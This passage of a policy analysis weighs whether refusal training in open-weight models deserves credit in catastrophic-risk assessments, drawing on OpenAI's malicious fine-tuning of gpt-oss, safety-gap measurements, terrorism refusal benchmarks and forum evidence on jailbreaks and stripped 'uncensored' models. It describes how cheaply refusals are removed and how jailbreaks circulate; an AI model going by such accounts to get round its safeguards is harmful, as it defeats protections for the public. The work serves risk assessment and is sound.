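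Gomes places little trust in refusals, conceding that people can remove them with very little computing, and does not claim that open models are inherently safe. The paper proposes building safeguards into the chips that train and run models, backed by an international inspection body. As a first step, these chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing power. That rule would probably miss the removal of refusals because removal takes so little computing, which is also Gomes's objection to the European guidelines. Existing chips would also stay in use for years without the new controls. A developer deciding on a release today could not count these safeguards, and Gomes gives no reason to count refusals instead.

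The most prominent defence of open weights in 2026 was an industry letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. It had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), and 235 by August 2, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

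The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. On security, they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

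The letter does not mention refusals. Its closest passage is a claim that a broad community can examine open models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. This work may well produce better safeguards for people who want them, but someone intent on misuse can keep the old version or remove the new protection. A signatory could accept the whole letter and still give refusals no credit, believing that the benefits of release outweigh the unmitigated risk.

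Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he agreed with much of the letter. But he wrote that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights, and he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that an attacker might quickly turn a biological virus into a weapon while the defence took years. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions. Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree about the effects of openness, and neither side's argument relies on trained refusals.

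### What survives of the case

Testing the shipped model is still worthwhile because it shows how the model will respond to people who never modify it, and it can expose poor refusal training before anyone attacks the model. A developer can also defend a release on marginal risk, provided it compares its model with rival models after removing refusals from all of them, and reports the result separately from any credit for safeguards.

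Counting refusals in full is justified only if almost none of the catastrophic risk comes from people who would use a copy modified to remove the refusals. The arguments about consistency, blame and existing models do not establish this. It might be true of a model so weak or obscure that nobody bothers to remove them, but such a model would seldom be rated high risk.

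## The case for counting refusals as nothing

The argument for giving refusals no credit has three steps:

1. A catastrophic-risk threshold concerns what a capable adversary could do with the model.
2. A capable adversary who has the weights can remove the refusals.
3. The assessor should therefore judge the model without its refusals.

Few people dispute that capable adversaries can remove refusals. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make undoing them laborious. The argument depends mainly on the premise about thresholds, which is partly the developer's choice. A developer could instead base its threshold on the total expected harm from everyone who might use the model. Refusals would then deserve some credit, because some users would give up when the model refused.

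One reason to concentrate on capable adversaries is that a biological attack takes long planning and laboratory work, and somebody prepared to do that is unlikely to stop at a refusal if a version of the model that doesn't refuse is available. Another is that a single success could be catastrophic, so stopping most attempts isn't enough if refusals fail against the people most likely to succeed. These reasons suggest that casual misusers account for a small share of catastrophic risk, but they don't show that the share is zero. An assessor who rounds it down to zero is choosing to be cautious because nobody can measure the share well or undo the release.

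The premise also needs adjusting for scenarios that involve unskilled people. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety framework as rating a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice may be unable to retrain a model but can download a copy from which someone else has removed the refusals. The "capable adversary" therefore has to include whoever removes the refusals, even if a different person uses the resulting model.

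Other recent work supports testing on this basis. Tse and colleagues explain that tests using only prompts give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that tests modifying the weights come closer to the true limit. They consider testing after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also recommends measuring performance after such fine-tuning. Meta's 2026 framework requires the company, when it publishes a model's weights, to consider adversaries who can retrain the model.

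### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues note that developers of earlier open models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They argue that this method had "one key flaw", because it covered only the released version and a determined attacker could retrain the model. So before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they used malicious fine-tuning to make the model as dangerous as they could.

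They first made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general scientific ability. They then trained further versions to improve at biology or hacking. Testing only a refusal-free version gives refusals no credit, but it shows only what the model can already do. A developer that stops there may still underestimate the worst case, because an adversary might also train the model to be more capable.

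Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The adversary's budget is therefore on the same scale as the cost of the original run, and the adversary mostly lacks the expertise to repeat it.

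For biology, the team trained the model to research questions with a web browser and gave it specialist material. The training included practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill at which the model had trailed experts most in early experiments. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

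OpenAI's researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model the company had already judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They did not fine-tune the three open-weight models, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous relative to them than it was.

The table summarises the four main biology tests. The expert baselines come from OpenAI's two documents, and the method for calculating them varies by test.

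| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
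| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols written by experts | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it exceeded the expert baseline. A developer that tested only the released version would have recorded no capability on this test.

On tacit knowledge, the result in the table differs from Zhang's report that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3. The discrepancy may arise because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while OpenAI tested the release version for its model card and found o3 ahead. The two models were close in both results.

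The biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In a wider evaluation that included tasks for AI agents and manual testing, SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as poor time management, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues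 estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but they would probably expose an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after this fine-tuning. The company then published the weights. Giving refusals no credit therefore rules out an open release only when the developer needs the refusals to get below the threshold.

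Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's final risk decision as holistic and say it also considers "available safeguards", so OpenAI did not adopt a general rule that refusals count for nothing. But the team removed refusals before measuring the fine-tuned model, so the central finding, that the model remained below High, does not depend on them.

The finding is also specific to models from 2025. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system it had released the month before, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach that level. Kimi K3 and other open models of 2026 need tests of their own. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe that release but do not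 say whether the evaluations included malicious fine-tuning.

### How the gap grows with model size

Researchers at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI have measured how much capability refusals can hide in models of different sizes. The "safety gap" is their term for the difference in dangerous capability between a safety-trained model and the same model without safeguards. In one case study, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared five of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

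Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied two scores. The first was accuracy on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to hazardous research. Its questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also recorded whichever answer the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer. The second score was the share of openly dangerous biology questions that the model answered instead of refusing. The researchers wrote 283 of these with the help of another AI model.

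Suppose a small model answers 40 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10 per cent of the dangerous requests. Its score is 4 per cent. If it complies with 90 per cent after someone removes the refusals, the score rises to 36, a gap of 32 points. A larger model with the same two compliance rates but 80 per cent accuracy would go from 8 to 72, a gap of 64 points. (These figures are invented.)

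The Llama models followed this general pattern. Larger models were more accurate, and they kept their knowledge when the researchers removed the refusals. The safety-trained versions tended to refuse the dangerous questions, while the modified versions answered them at high rates. The gap between the two versions therefore widened with model size, and only 51 training examples were enough to produce it.

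The gap widens partly because of how the researchers built the score. If compliance goes from near zero to near 100 per cent in every model, the gap roughly equals accuracy, so it must grow if larger models know more. The score is also a crude measure of danger. A model that answered every dangerous request but guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions would score about 25 per cent without knowing anything useful. Correct answers to exam questions also don't show that a model could guide someone through a long laboratory project.

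The result still matters for developers that test only the version they plan to release, because on this measure such tests understate capability most for the largest models, which are also the most likely to be near a threshold. Tse and colleagues cite the result in recommending that developers estimate the gap before training, when they can still change a model's size or put more effort into safety. The result does not show whether the people behind most catastrophic risk would use a modified version, so it can't establish on its own that refusals deserve no credit.

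### Few adversaries have OpenAI's resources

OpenAI assumed an adversary with millions of dollars' worth of computing power and training methods as good as its own. Critics of the worst-case approach can reasonably object that hardly anyone fits this description.

This is a good reason to specify the adversary carefully. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about adversaries unstated or describe them inconsistently. He proposes describing each adversary by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would settle these details before testing, as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. This would prevent them from choosing a weaker adversary after seeing an inconvenient result.

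But the objection applies mostly to the additional training, because removing refusals costs far less. An assessor who thinks OpenAI's adversary is unrealistic can leave out the specialist biology training and test the model with only its refusals removed. That would lower the risk estimate without giving refusals any credit, though perhaps not by much, since Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to removing refusals and using a browser.

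People who use a copy of a model with its refusals removed also don't need the skills to remove them, so the number of people with those skills matters less than whether one of them makes such a copy and shares it. Wallace and colleagues reasoned similarly when they chose their adversary. Assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have, which helped them estimate the most a novice could gain from the model.

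The objection is stronger where sharing is slow or the model is too large for most people to run. Refusals may then prevent some serious misuse, and an assessor can try to estimate how much by weighting different kinds of actor. Anyone who defends giving refusals no credit has to argue that this benefit is too small or too temporary to affect a decision the developer can't reverse.

### Developers might stop training refusals

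Refusal training costs money and can make a model reject legitimate requests. If it never improves a model's risk rating, a developer might reduce or drop it. The released model would then help casual misusers who would have given up at a refusal, so a rule intended to make assessments more cautious could increase harm.

A framework can require refusals without counting them towards a catastrophic-risk threshold. Most requests that a model should refuse concern harassment, self-harm, sexual exploitation, fraud and other everyday harms rather than mass casualties, and many of the people who make them will not look for a version with the refusals removed. A developer can set minimum refusal rates for these requests and still test for catastrophic risk on a version without refusals. It can also require the shipped model to refuse requests about weapons, as long as it doesn't use those refusals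 to lower the model's risk rating.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its usual content policies and published the results in the model card, even though it gave the refusals no credit in its malicious fine-tuning test. On a set of difficult, realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 97 per cent of the time for sexual content involving minors, 82 per cent for violent wrongdoing and 69 per cent for non-violent wrongdoing. In most categories it did better than o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. When tested with known jailbreaks, it avoided unsafe answers about 98 per cent of the time or more in each of four categories.

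Developers have other reasons to train refusals. Businesses that build products on an open model generally don't want it to produce abuse or criminal advice, and a developer that also hosts the model needs refusals for its own service. These incentives are probably weaker for a small laboratory competing mainly on capability, so a framework or regulator might need to set an explicit minimum for refusal training.

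A no-credit rule could also give developers more reason to work on safeguards that last. The malicious fine-tuning test measures how dangerous a model is after an attack, so a safeguard that survives the attack lowers the score without any special allowance. In the earlier example, the refusal-free model scored 60 for catastrophic risk. If a new training method kept the score at 35 even after a well-funded attempt to undo it, the developer could record 35. Since Casper and colleagues expect enough fine-tuning to defeat any safeguard, the developer would also have to state how large an attack the score accounts for.

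The same approach can expose safeguards that don't work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To check the effect of the smaller datasets, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them. o4-mini's training had not included the reduction, yet the two models did about equally well on biology. A developer that assumed the reduction had worked would have claimed a benefit that did not show up in the test.

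### Outsiders may do better than the developer

Even a refusal-free model that the developer has trained for harm may not show the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple. They did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Outsiders can keep improving a published model for years with better data and methods, while the developer has to finish testing before release. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

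METR, which reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, described further limits. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and by its own count it adopted 9 of METR's 17. The review did not cover adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR (2025) gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which other people could misuse. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

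These problems weaken the claim that malicious fine-tuning establishes a model's maximum risk, but they are not a reason to count refusals as a mitigation. If outsiders can make the model more dangerous than the developer did, the test result is already too low, and reducing it further to account for refusals would make the estimate less accurate. It is better to leave a margin between the test result and the release threshold. The margin should be wider when the developer had little time or data, or expects methods to improve quickly. Independent testers can also look for weaknesses that the developer missed.

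OpenAI's results left it uncertain how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below the High threshold. The model was behind o3 on most tests, but METR describes o3 as close to the threshold itself. In OpenAI's earlier biology evaluations, o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four tests, all but the one on published protocols. METR therefore considered that test especially important in deciding whether a model was High. OpenAI added training data aimed at the skill it tests, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss still fell short of the experts.

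METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much more dangerous an adversary would have to make gpt-oss for OpenAI to rate it High under its own framework.

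## The case for counting refusals in part, because they stop casual misuse

Casual misusers probably account for a large share of the risk for many kinds of harm, and an assessor who gives refusals no credit has to treat that share as zero. Somebody who asks a model for a threatening message in a moment of anger may drop the idea when it refuses. To carry on with a copy that has had its refusals removed, that person would have to know that such copies exist, choose one, and have a computer that can run it, and some people would give up at each step. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect many users to leave safeguards in place.

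Most people also use AI models as supplied. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and the most popular of these, such as ChatGPT, are hosted products whose users cannot alter the weights. Open-weight models are popular too. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. One organisation can download the same model many times, so the total does not measure the number of users, and it does not show how many people used a version without refusals.

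### Calculating partial credit

An assessor can divide the people who might misuse a model into classes and estimate the effect of refusals on each. The credit, *C*, is then:

*C* = sum over all classes of (*w* × *s*)

Here *w* is a class's share of the expected harm that the model would cause without safeguards, and *s* is the fraction of that class's harm that refusals prevent. (The earlier formula used *s* for the casual misusers' share, which is now *w*.) Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The residual risk is *P* × (1 − *C*), where *P* is still the pre-mitigation risk.

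The value of *s* is usually lower than the refusal rate, because some people who are refused get help another way. Suppose 100 people, each likely to do the same amount of harm, ask a model for help with a scam, and it refuses them all at first. Twenty reword the request until the model answers, 15 switch to another model that will help, five find a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and 60 give up. Because only those 60 are stopped, *s* is 0.6 despite a refusal rate of 100 per cent.

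The table applies the formula to two kinds of harm, using invented figures. Determined misusers have an *s* of 0 for both, because they will get a version without refusals.

| Kind of harm | Casual misusers' share of the harm (*w*) | Credit at release (*s* = 0.6) | Credit once stripped copies spread (*s* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday fraud | 90% | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Mass-casualty weapon | 5% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

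Refusals at first prevent just over half of the expected harm from fraud, which is a worthwhile reduction. They prevent less than a fifth once copies with the refusals removed are so convenient that many casual misusers come across one.

For a mass-casualty weapon, refusals make almost no difference at either point. In the earlier example, a model scored 60 for catastrophic risk, and the developer would not release anything above 20. Credit of 0.03 lowers the score to 58.2. Better refusal training would hardly help, because *C* cannot exceed the casual misusers' share of the harm. Even if refusals stopped every casual misuser, the model would still score 57.

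*s* may fall after release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss appeared after OpenAI released it. Suppose *s* is 0.6 for one month and 0.2 for the next 23, with misuse spread evenly over the two years. The average is about 0.22, and the credit for fraud is about 0.2 instead of 0.54. The credit would be higher if most misuse happened in the first few weeks.

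### Expected harm and worst cases

This calculation suits a framework that limits total expected harm. Catastrophic-risk thresholds more often depend on whether a model would enable someone to carry out a threat scenario. The main question under Meta's 2026 framework, for example, is whether the model could substantially contribute to such a scenario. Under that kind of test, an assessor looks at the people for whom the model makes the scenario most feasible, regardless of how many others the refusals stop.

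Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a framework forbids release if a model would give anyone more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out a particular attack. A determined group that removes the refusals has a 1 in 100 chance. The model fails even if its refusals would stop 10,000 casual users, because the group's chance stays the same. Refusals can count under this test only if the scenario leaves out everyone who could get a version of the model without them. A developer could write its scenarios that way, which is one reason to adopt Zhang's proposal that developers describe their adversaries before testing.

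There is a good argument for adding up expected harm instead. A model that slightly helps a million people could cause more deaths than one that greatly helps a single group, and a test based only on the most dangerous group would miss this. Using expected harm also lets a developer compare a release's risks and benefits on the same terms.

The developer needs values for *w* and *s*, but mass-casualty attacks are too rare to estimate them from. Sometimes this doesn't matter. If casual misusers accounted for 30 per cent of the risk from mass-casualty weapons instead of 5, the model that scored 60 would still score about 49 after credit, far above the limit of 20.

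The share of risk that comes from casual misusers matters much more when a model is close to the limit. If that share were 30 per cent, a model with a pre-mitigation score of 22 would fall to about 18, and the developer could release it. If it were 5 per cent, the model would fall only to about 21, and the developer could not release it. Partial credit therefore changes the decision mainly in close cases. In those cases, the developer would be using a number that nobody has measured to justify a release it cannot reverse.

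### Low-skilled people seeking known weapons

One of Meta's threat scenarios seems more favourable to partial credit. In it, people with low or moderate skill use a model to help produce known chemical or biological weapons. An assessor might reason that such people can't retrain a model, treat them all as casual misusers, and give refusals far more credit than 0.03.

But these people lack laboratory skill, which they don't need to download a copy of the model with its refusals removed. Even if its members are novices in biology, a group prepared to spend months repeating failed experiments is determined to cause harm, and a refusal is unlikely to stop it.

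Some groups will still give up, and an assessor may want to count them. Suppose 20 groups consider an attack, and eight of them abandon it when the model refuses. Refusals stopped 40 per cent of the groups, but *s* should be set at 0.4 only if all 20 were equally likely to succeed. The groups that give up at a refusal would probably also have given up at the first failed experiment.

Suppose each of the eight who gave up had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each of the 12 who carried on has a 1 in 100 chance. Without refusals, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.128. Refusals prevent 0.008 of that, or about 6 per cent, so *s* is about 0.06, and the model that scored 60 before mitigation scores about 56 after it. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that every successful attack does equal harm. Estimating *s* by counting people gives too high a figure wherever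 persistent people are more likely to succeed, as they almost certainly are in laboratory work.

Refusals may have more effect than this because the most capable models need powerful hardware. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of stripped models and the applications built on them, found that 41 per cent of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the range that runs most easily on laptops and home graphics cards. Models of that size are usually much less capable than those near a catastrophic-risk threshold. A small group might easily find a stripped model, but not a stripped copy of the model the developer is assessing or a computer powerful enough to run it.

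That group couldn't run the original weights either. It would have to use the model through a hosting company, and if every host offered only the version that refuses, the refusals would be a real obstacle until a company hosted a copy with them removed. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that sells access to uncensored models alongside mainstream ones, in one case at 20 US cents per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words). The hosted models it describes are not the largest available, but nothing prevents a similar company from offering a larger one.

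Refusals might also matter before a group has formed. A person who asks about nerve agents out of curiosity or resentment might lose interest when the model refuses, and never go on to plan an attack. That would justify giving refusals more credit than the calculation above does. But a refusal might also prompt a curious person to look for an uncensored model. There is no good evidence for how often either happens.

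An assessor who estimates expected harm can therefore give refusals some credit in this scenario, though probably not much. There is less reason to give credit if the question is whether the model could substantially contribute to the scenario, because the 12 groups that carried on are enough to make the answer yes.

### How often models refuse would-be terrorists

Refusals can deter misuse only if the model refuses. The most relevant recent test is in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), from the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. The group built a benchmark from real terrorist uses of AI and put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers checked whether each response gave useful help beyond what a web search would easily find.

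The models refused outright in 57 per cent of responses. In another 15 per cent, they began with a refusal but then supplied the requested material. A developer that counted these responses as refusals would considerably overstate the protection.

These results set an upper limit on *s*. If a third of the responses were useful to an attacker, refusals could prevent at most about two thirds of the harm, even if everyone asked only once. The real figure would be lower, because people can try again. When the testers presented a request as research, without changing its technical content, the models complied 42 per cent of the time instead of 17. Rewording a request like that takes no technical skill, so many casual misusers could do it.

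The ceiling also depends on the weapon. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, knives and other blades, or ways of acquiring firearms. The figure for chemical weapons is directly relevant to Meta's scenario. A developer that measured refusals mainly on explosives would claim much more credit for chemical weapons than its model's refusal rate justified.

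These averages cover models of very uneven quality. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. An open-weight model can evidently refuse about as well as a good hosted one when people use it unmodified. In a different test, about biology, Meta's hosted assistant refused 98 per cent of the prompts, which also suggests that a developer can do much better than the average here.

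Two of the models that Tech Against Terrorism tested were stripped copies, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. The contrast with the other models is evidence that refusal training greatly limits what a casual misuser gets from a model, and equally good evidence that refusals offer almost no protection once somebody has a stripped copy.

The benchmark covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified, and it measured how models respond, not what people do next. The organisation also tracks real cases, and has found more than 30 in which AI helped with the practical side of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The organisation's announcement doesn't break them down by whether a model had refused the person first, or whether anyone used a copy of a model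 with its refusals removed.

### Which models criminals choose

The evidence about cybercrime is better. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of underground forums for discussions of AI. They collected 97,895 threads posted between November 2022 and December 2025, analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the search to July 2026.

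Forum members mostly adopted mainstream AI products. "Dark AI" services, which sellers advertised as having no guardrails, drew a good deal of early interest, but much of the discussion consisted of people asking for free access. Those who tried the services often found them of little use. One seller eventually admitted that the product was just an unrestricted chatbot built on a model anyone could download. Interest declined from early 2024, and members turned to sharing jailbreaks for mainstream models.

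From late 2024, members complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. Hughes and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that guardrails make it harder for newcomers to use AI for cybercrime at scale. In 2026 they found members still trying to get round restrictions, using increasingly elaborate methods.

This supports partial credit for hosted models more than for open weights. Jailbreaks stopped working because the companies kept changing their hosted systems. Forum members then began sharing established jailbreaks for open models that they could run offline, since nobody could update those models to block the jailbreaks. They complained that the open models were slower and less useful, and needed expensive hardware. The quality of the models held these people back, and that obstacle shrinks as open models improve.

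Refusals may also get credit for preventing crimes that AI would not have helped with anyway. Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled members got little from AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts, while the people who benefited could already program. If novice hackers would have gained almost nothing from a model without refusals, then refusals did little to stop them. The low rate of AI-assisted hacking by novices partly reflects a low risk before mitigation.

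Forum discussions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI successfully may have less reason to post about it, though they would have expected more evidence if the gains were large. Their study concentrates on ordinary underground forums, not on organised crime or government hackers, and it offers little evidence about anyone seeking a biological weapon.

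The clearest sign that refusals prevent casual misuse comes from sexualised images of real people. In 2023, a seller on one of the forums charged a dollar for each fake nude image. In early 2026, the image generator in Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, began producing such images with very few restrictions, and people called for the whole platform to be banned. Hughes and colleagues contrast models that take real effort to misuse with one that lets any untrained user create these images at scale. The comparison is rough, because Grok also had better technology and a large audience, but it fits the idea that many people will do harm only when it is effortless.

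Research on stripped models also suggests that their use has depended more on convenience than on supply. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before a surge in the number of stripped models, and it coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install them with a single command.

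This gives some support to the case for partial credit, because it implies that small obstacles put people off. But other people keep removing the obstacles. 10a Labs found 110 application projects that mention the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical knowledge can chat with an uncensored model through a bot. Someone who would never look for a stripped copy may still come across such a bot, so *s* can fall even if casual misusers become no more determined.

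Most of these applications are not obviously criminal. 10a Labs classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. It called the rest ambiguous, and general-purpose chatbots were the largest group. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, mainly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. It also reports that one application had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Some people will evidently pay for a model without refusals, and experienced forum members were teaching newcomers to build their own.

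Download figures are less informative. Lin and colleagues identified more than 11,000 uncensored models and found that people had downloaded 25 of them over a million times each. But their definition of "uncensored" includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that many people build on. Counting all those downloads as attempts to avoid refusals would make casual misusers look far more determined than they are.

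### Measuring deterrence

No published study appears to have measured how many people abandon a harmful plan because an open-weight model refused to help. Bengio and colleagues list the real-world effectiveness of technical measures against misuse of open-weight models as a key evidence gap. They also note that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime remain limited, so *w* is uncertain even for fraud. A developer that gives refusals partial credit today therefore has to guess both *w* and how many people refusals deter.

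An experiment could measure *s* fairly directly. Researchers would train an open-weight model to refuse a harmless task, such as writing about a made-up forbidden subject, and pay volunteers to complete the task in whatever way they liked. Half the volunteers would start with the model that refuses, and half with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. If 36 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second finished the task, refusals would have prevented 60 per cent of the completions, and *s* would be 0.6.

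The researchers could also record whether people reworded the request, switched models, or found a stripped copy. They could vary the payment, say from $5 to $500, to see how quickly *s* falls as people become more motivated. With stripped copies of the test model in circulation, they could repeat the experiment every few months to measure the decline in *s* as those copies become easier to find.

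Because the volunteers are not criminals and their tasks are harmless, researchers would need to compare the results with evidence from real misuse. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of illicit services, such as fake nude images. If guardrails make the work harder, prices should stay high until a convenient model without guardrails appears, then drop. Police and researchers could also record, for each known case, which model the person used, whether it refused, and what the person did next. Those records would understate deterrence, because people who gave up after a refusal would seldom appear in them.

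None of this would produce a reliable figure for mass-casualty weapons, but the experiment could provide an upper limit, since *s* should be lower for people with stronger motives. If refusals stopped hardly any volunteers who stood to earn $500, a developer could not reasonably claim that refusals would stop someone who had spent months planning a biological attack.

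## How easily refusals are removed, and whether they can be made to last

Refusals deter fewer people as it becomes easier to get a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Removing refusals from the open-weight models that researchers and journalists have tried takes little time, money or skill, and people can often download a copy with the refusals already removed. Researchers are working on safeguards that would last longer and have had some success on small models.

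### What removal costs

In the 2023 experiments on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned earlier, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make both models answer most harmful requests, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). This cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models also complied with kinds of request that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that the training had only exposed behaviour the models were already capable of.

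Two years later, even safeguards designed to be sturdier were easy to undo. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fewer than 100 examples could reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. This figure applies only to unlearning, so it doesn't show whether ordinary refusals had become harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues described methods for reducing risk from open-weight models as immature.

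In May 2026, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The modified model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. Google, whose Gemma 3 was also tested, said such removal is a known technical challenge for all open models. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company pointed to its pre-release capability assessments under its 2026 framework, and neither that person nor Google claimed that refusals would survive.

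Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this was once a job for a senior data scientist, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it (WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). Alice tests models for developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A laptop at that price can also run only small models. But the Financial Times test supports his point about skill.

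### Why finding a copy matters more than making one

Most people who use a model with its refusals removed did not remove them themselves. If somebody spends $1,000 removing the refusals from a large model and 10,000 people download the result, the work costs 10 cents per user. A better safeguard that made removal a hundred times as expensive would raise that to only $10 per user, and the users would probably pay none of it, because people usually give these models away.

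A safeguard against removal therefore has to take more resources to defeat than the most willing publisher will commit. The resources of a typical misuser matter much less. The publisher may not want to hurt anyone. The maker of one popular removal tool told NPR that he objects to a few large companies deciding what AI may say. People with that motive have no interest in weapons, but a stripped copy they publish will also answer questions from people seeking to build them.

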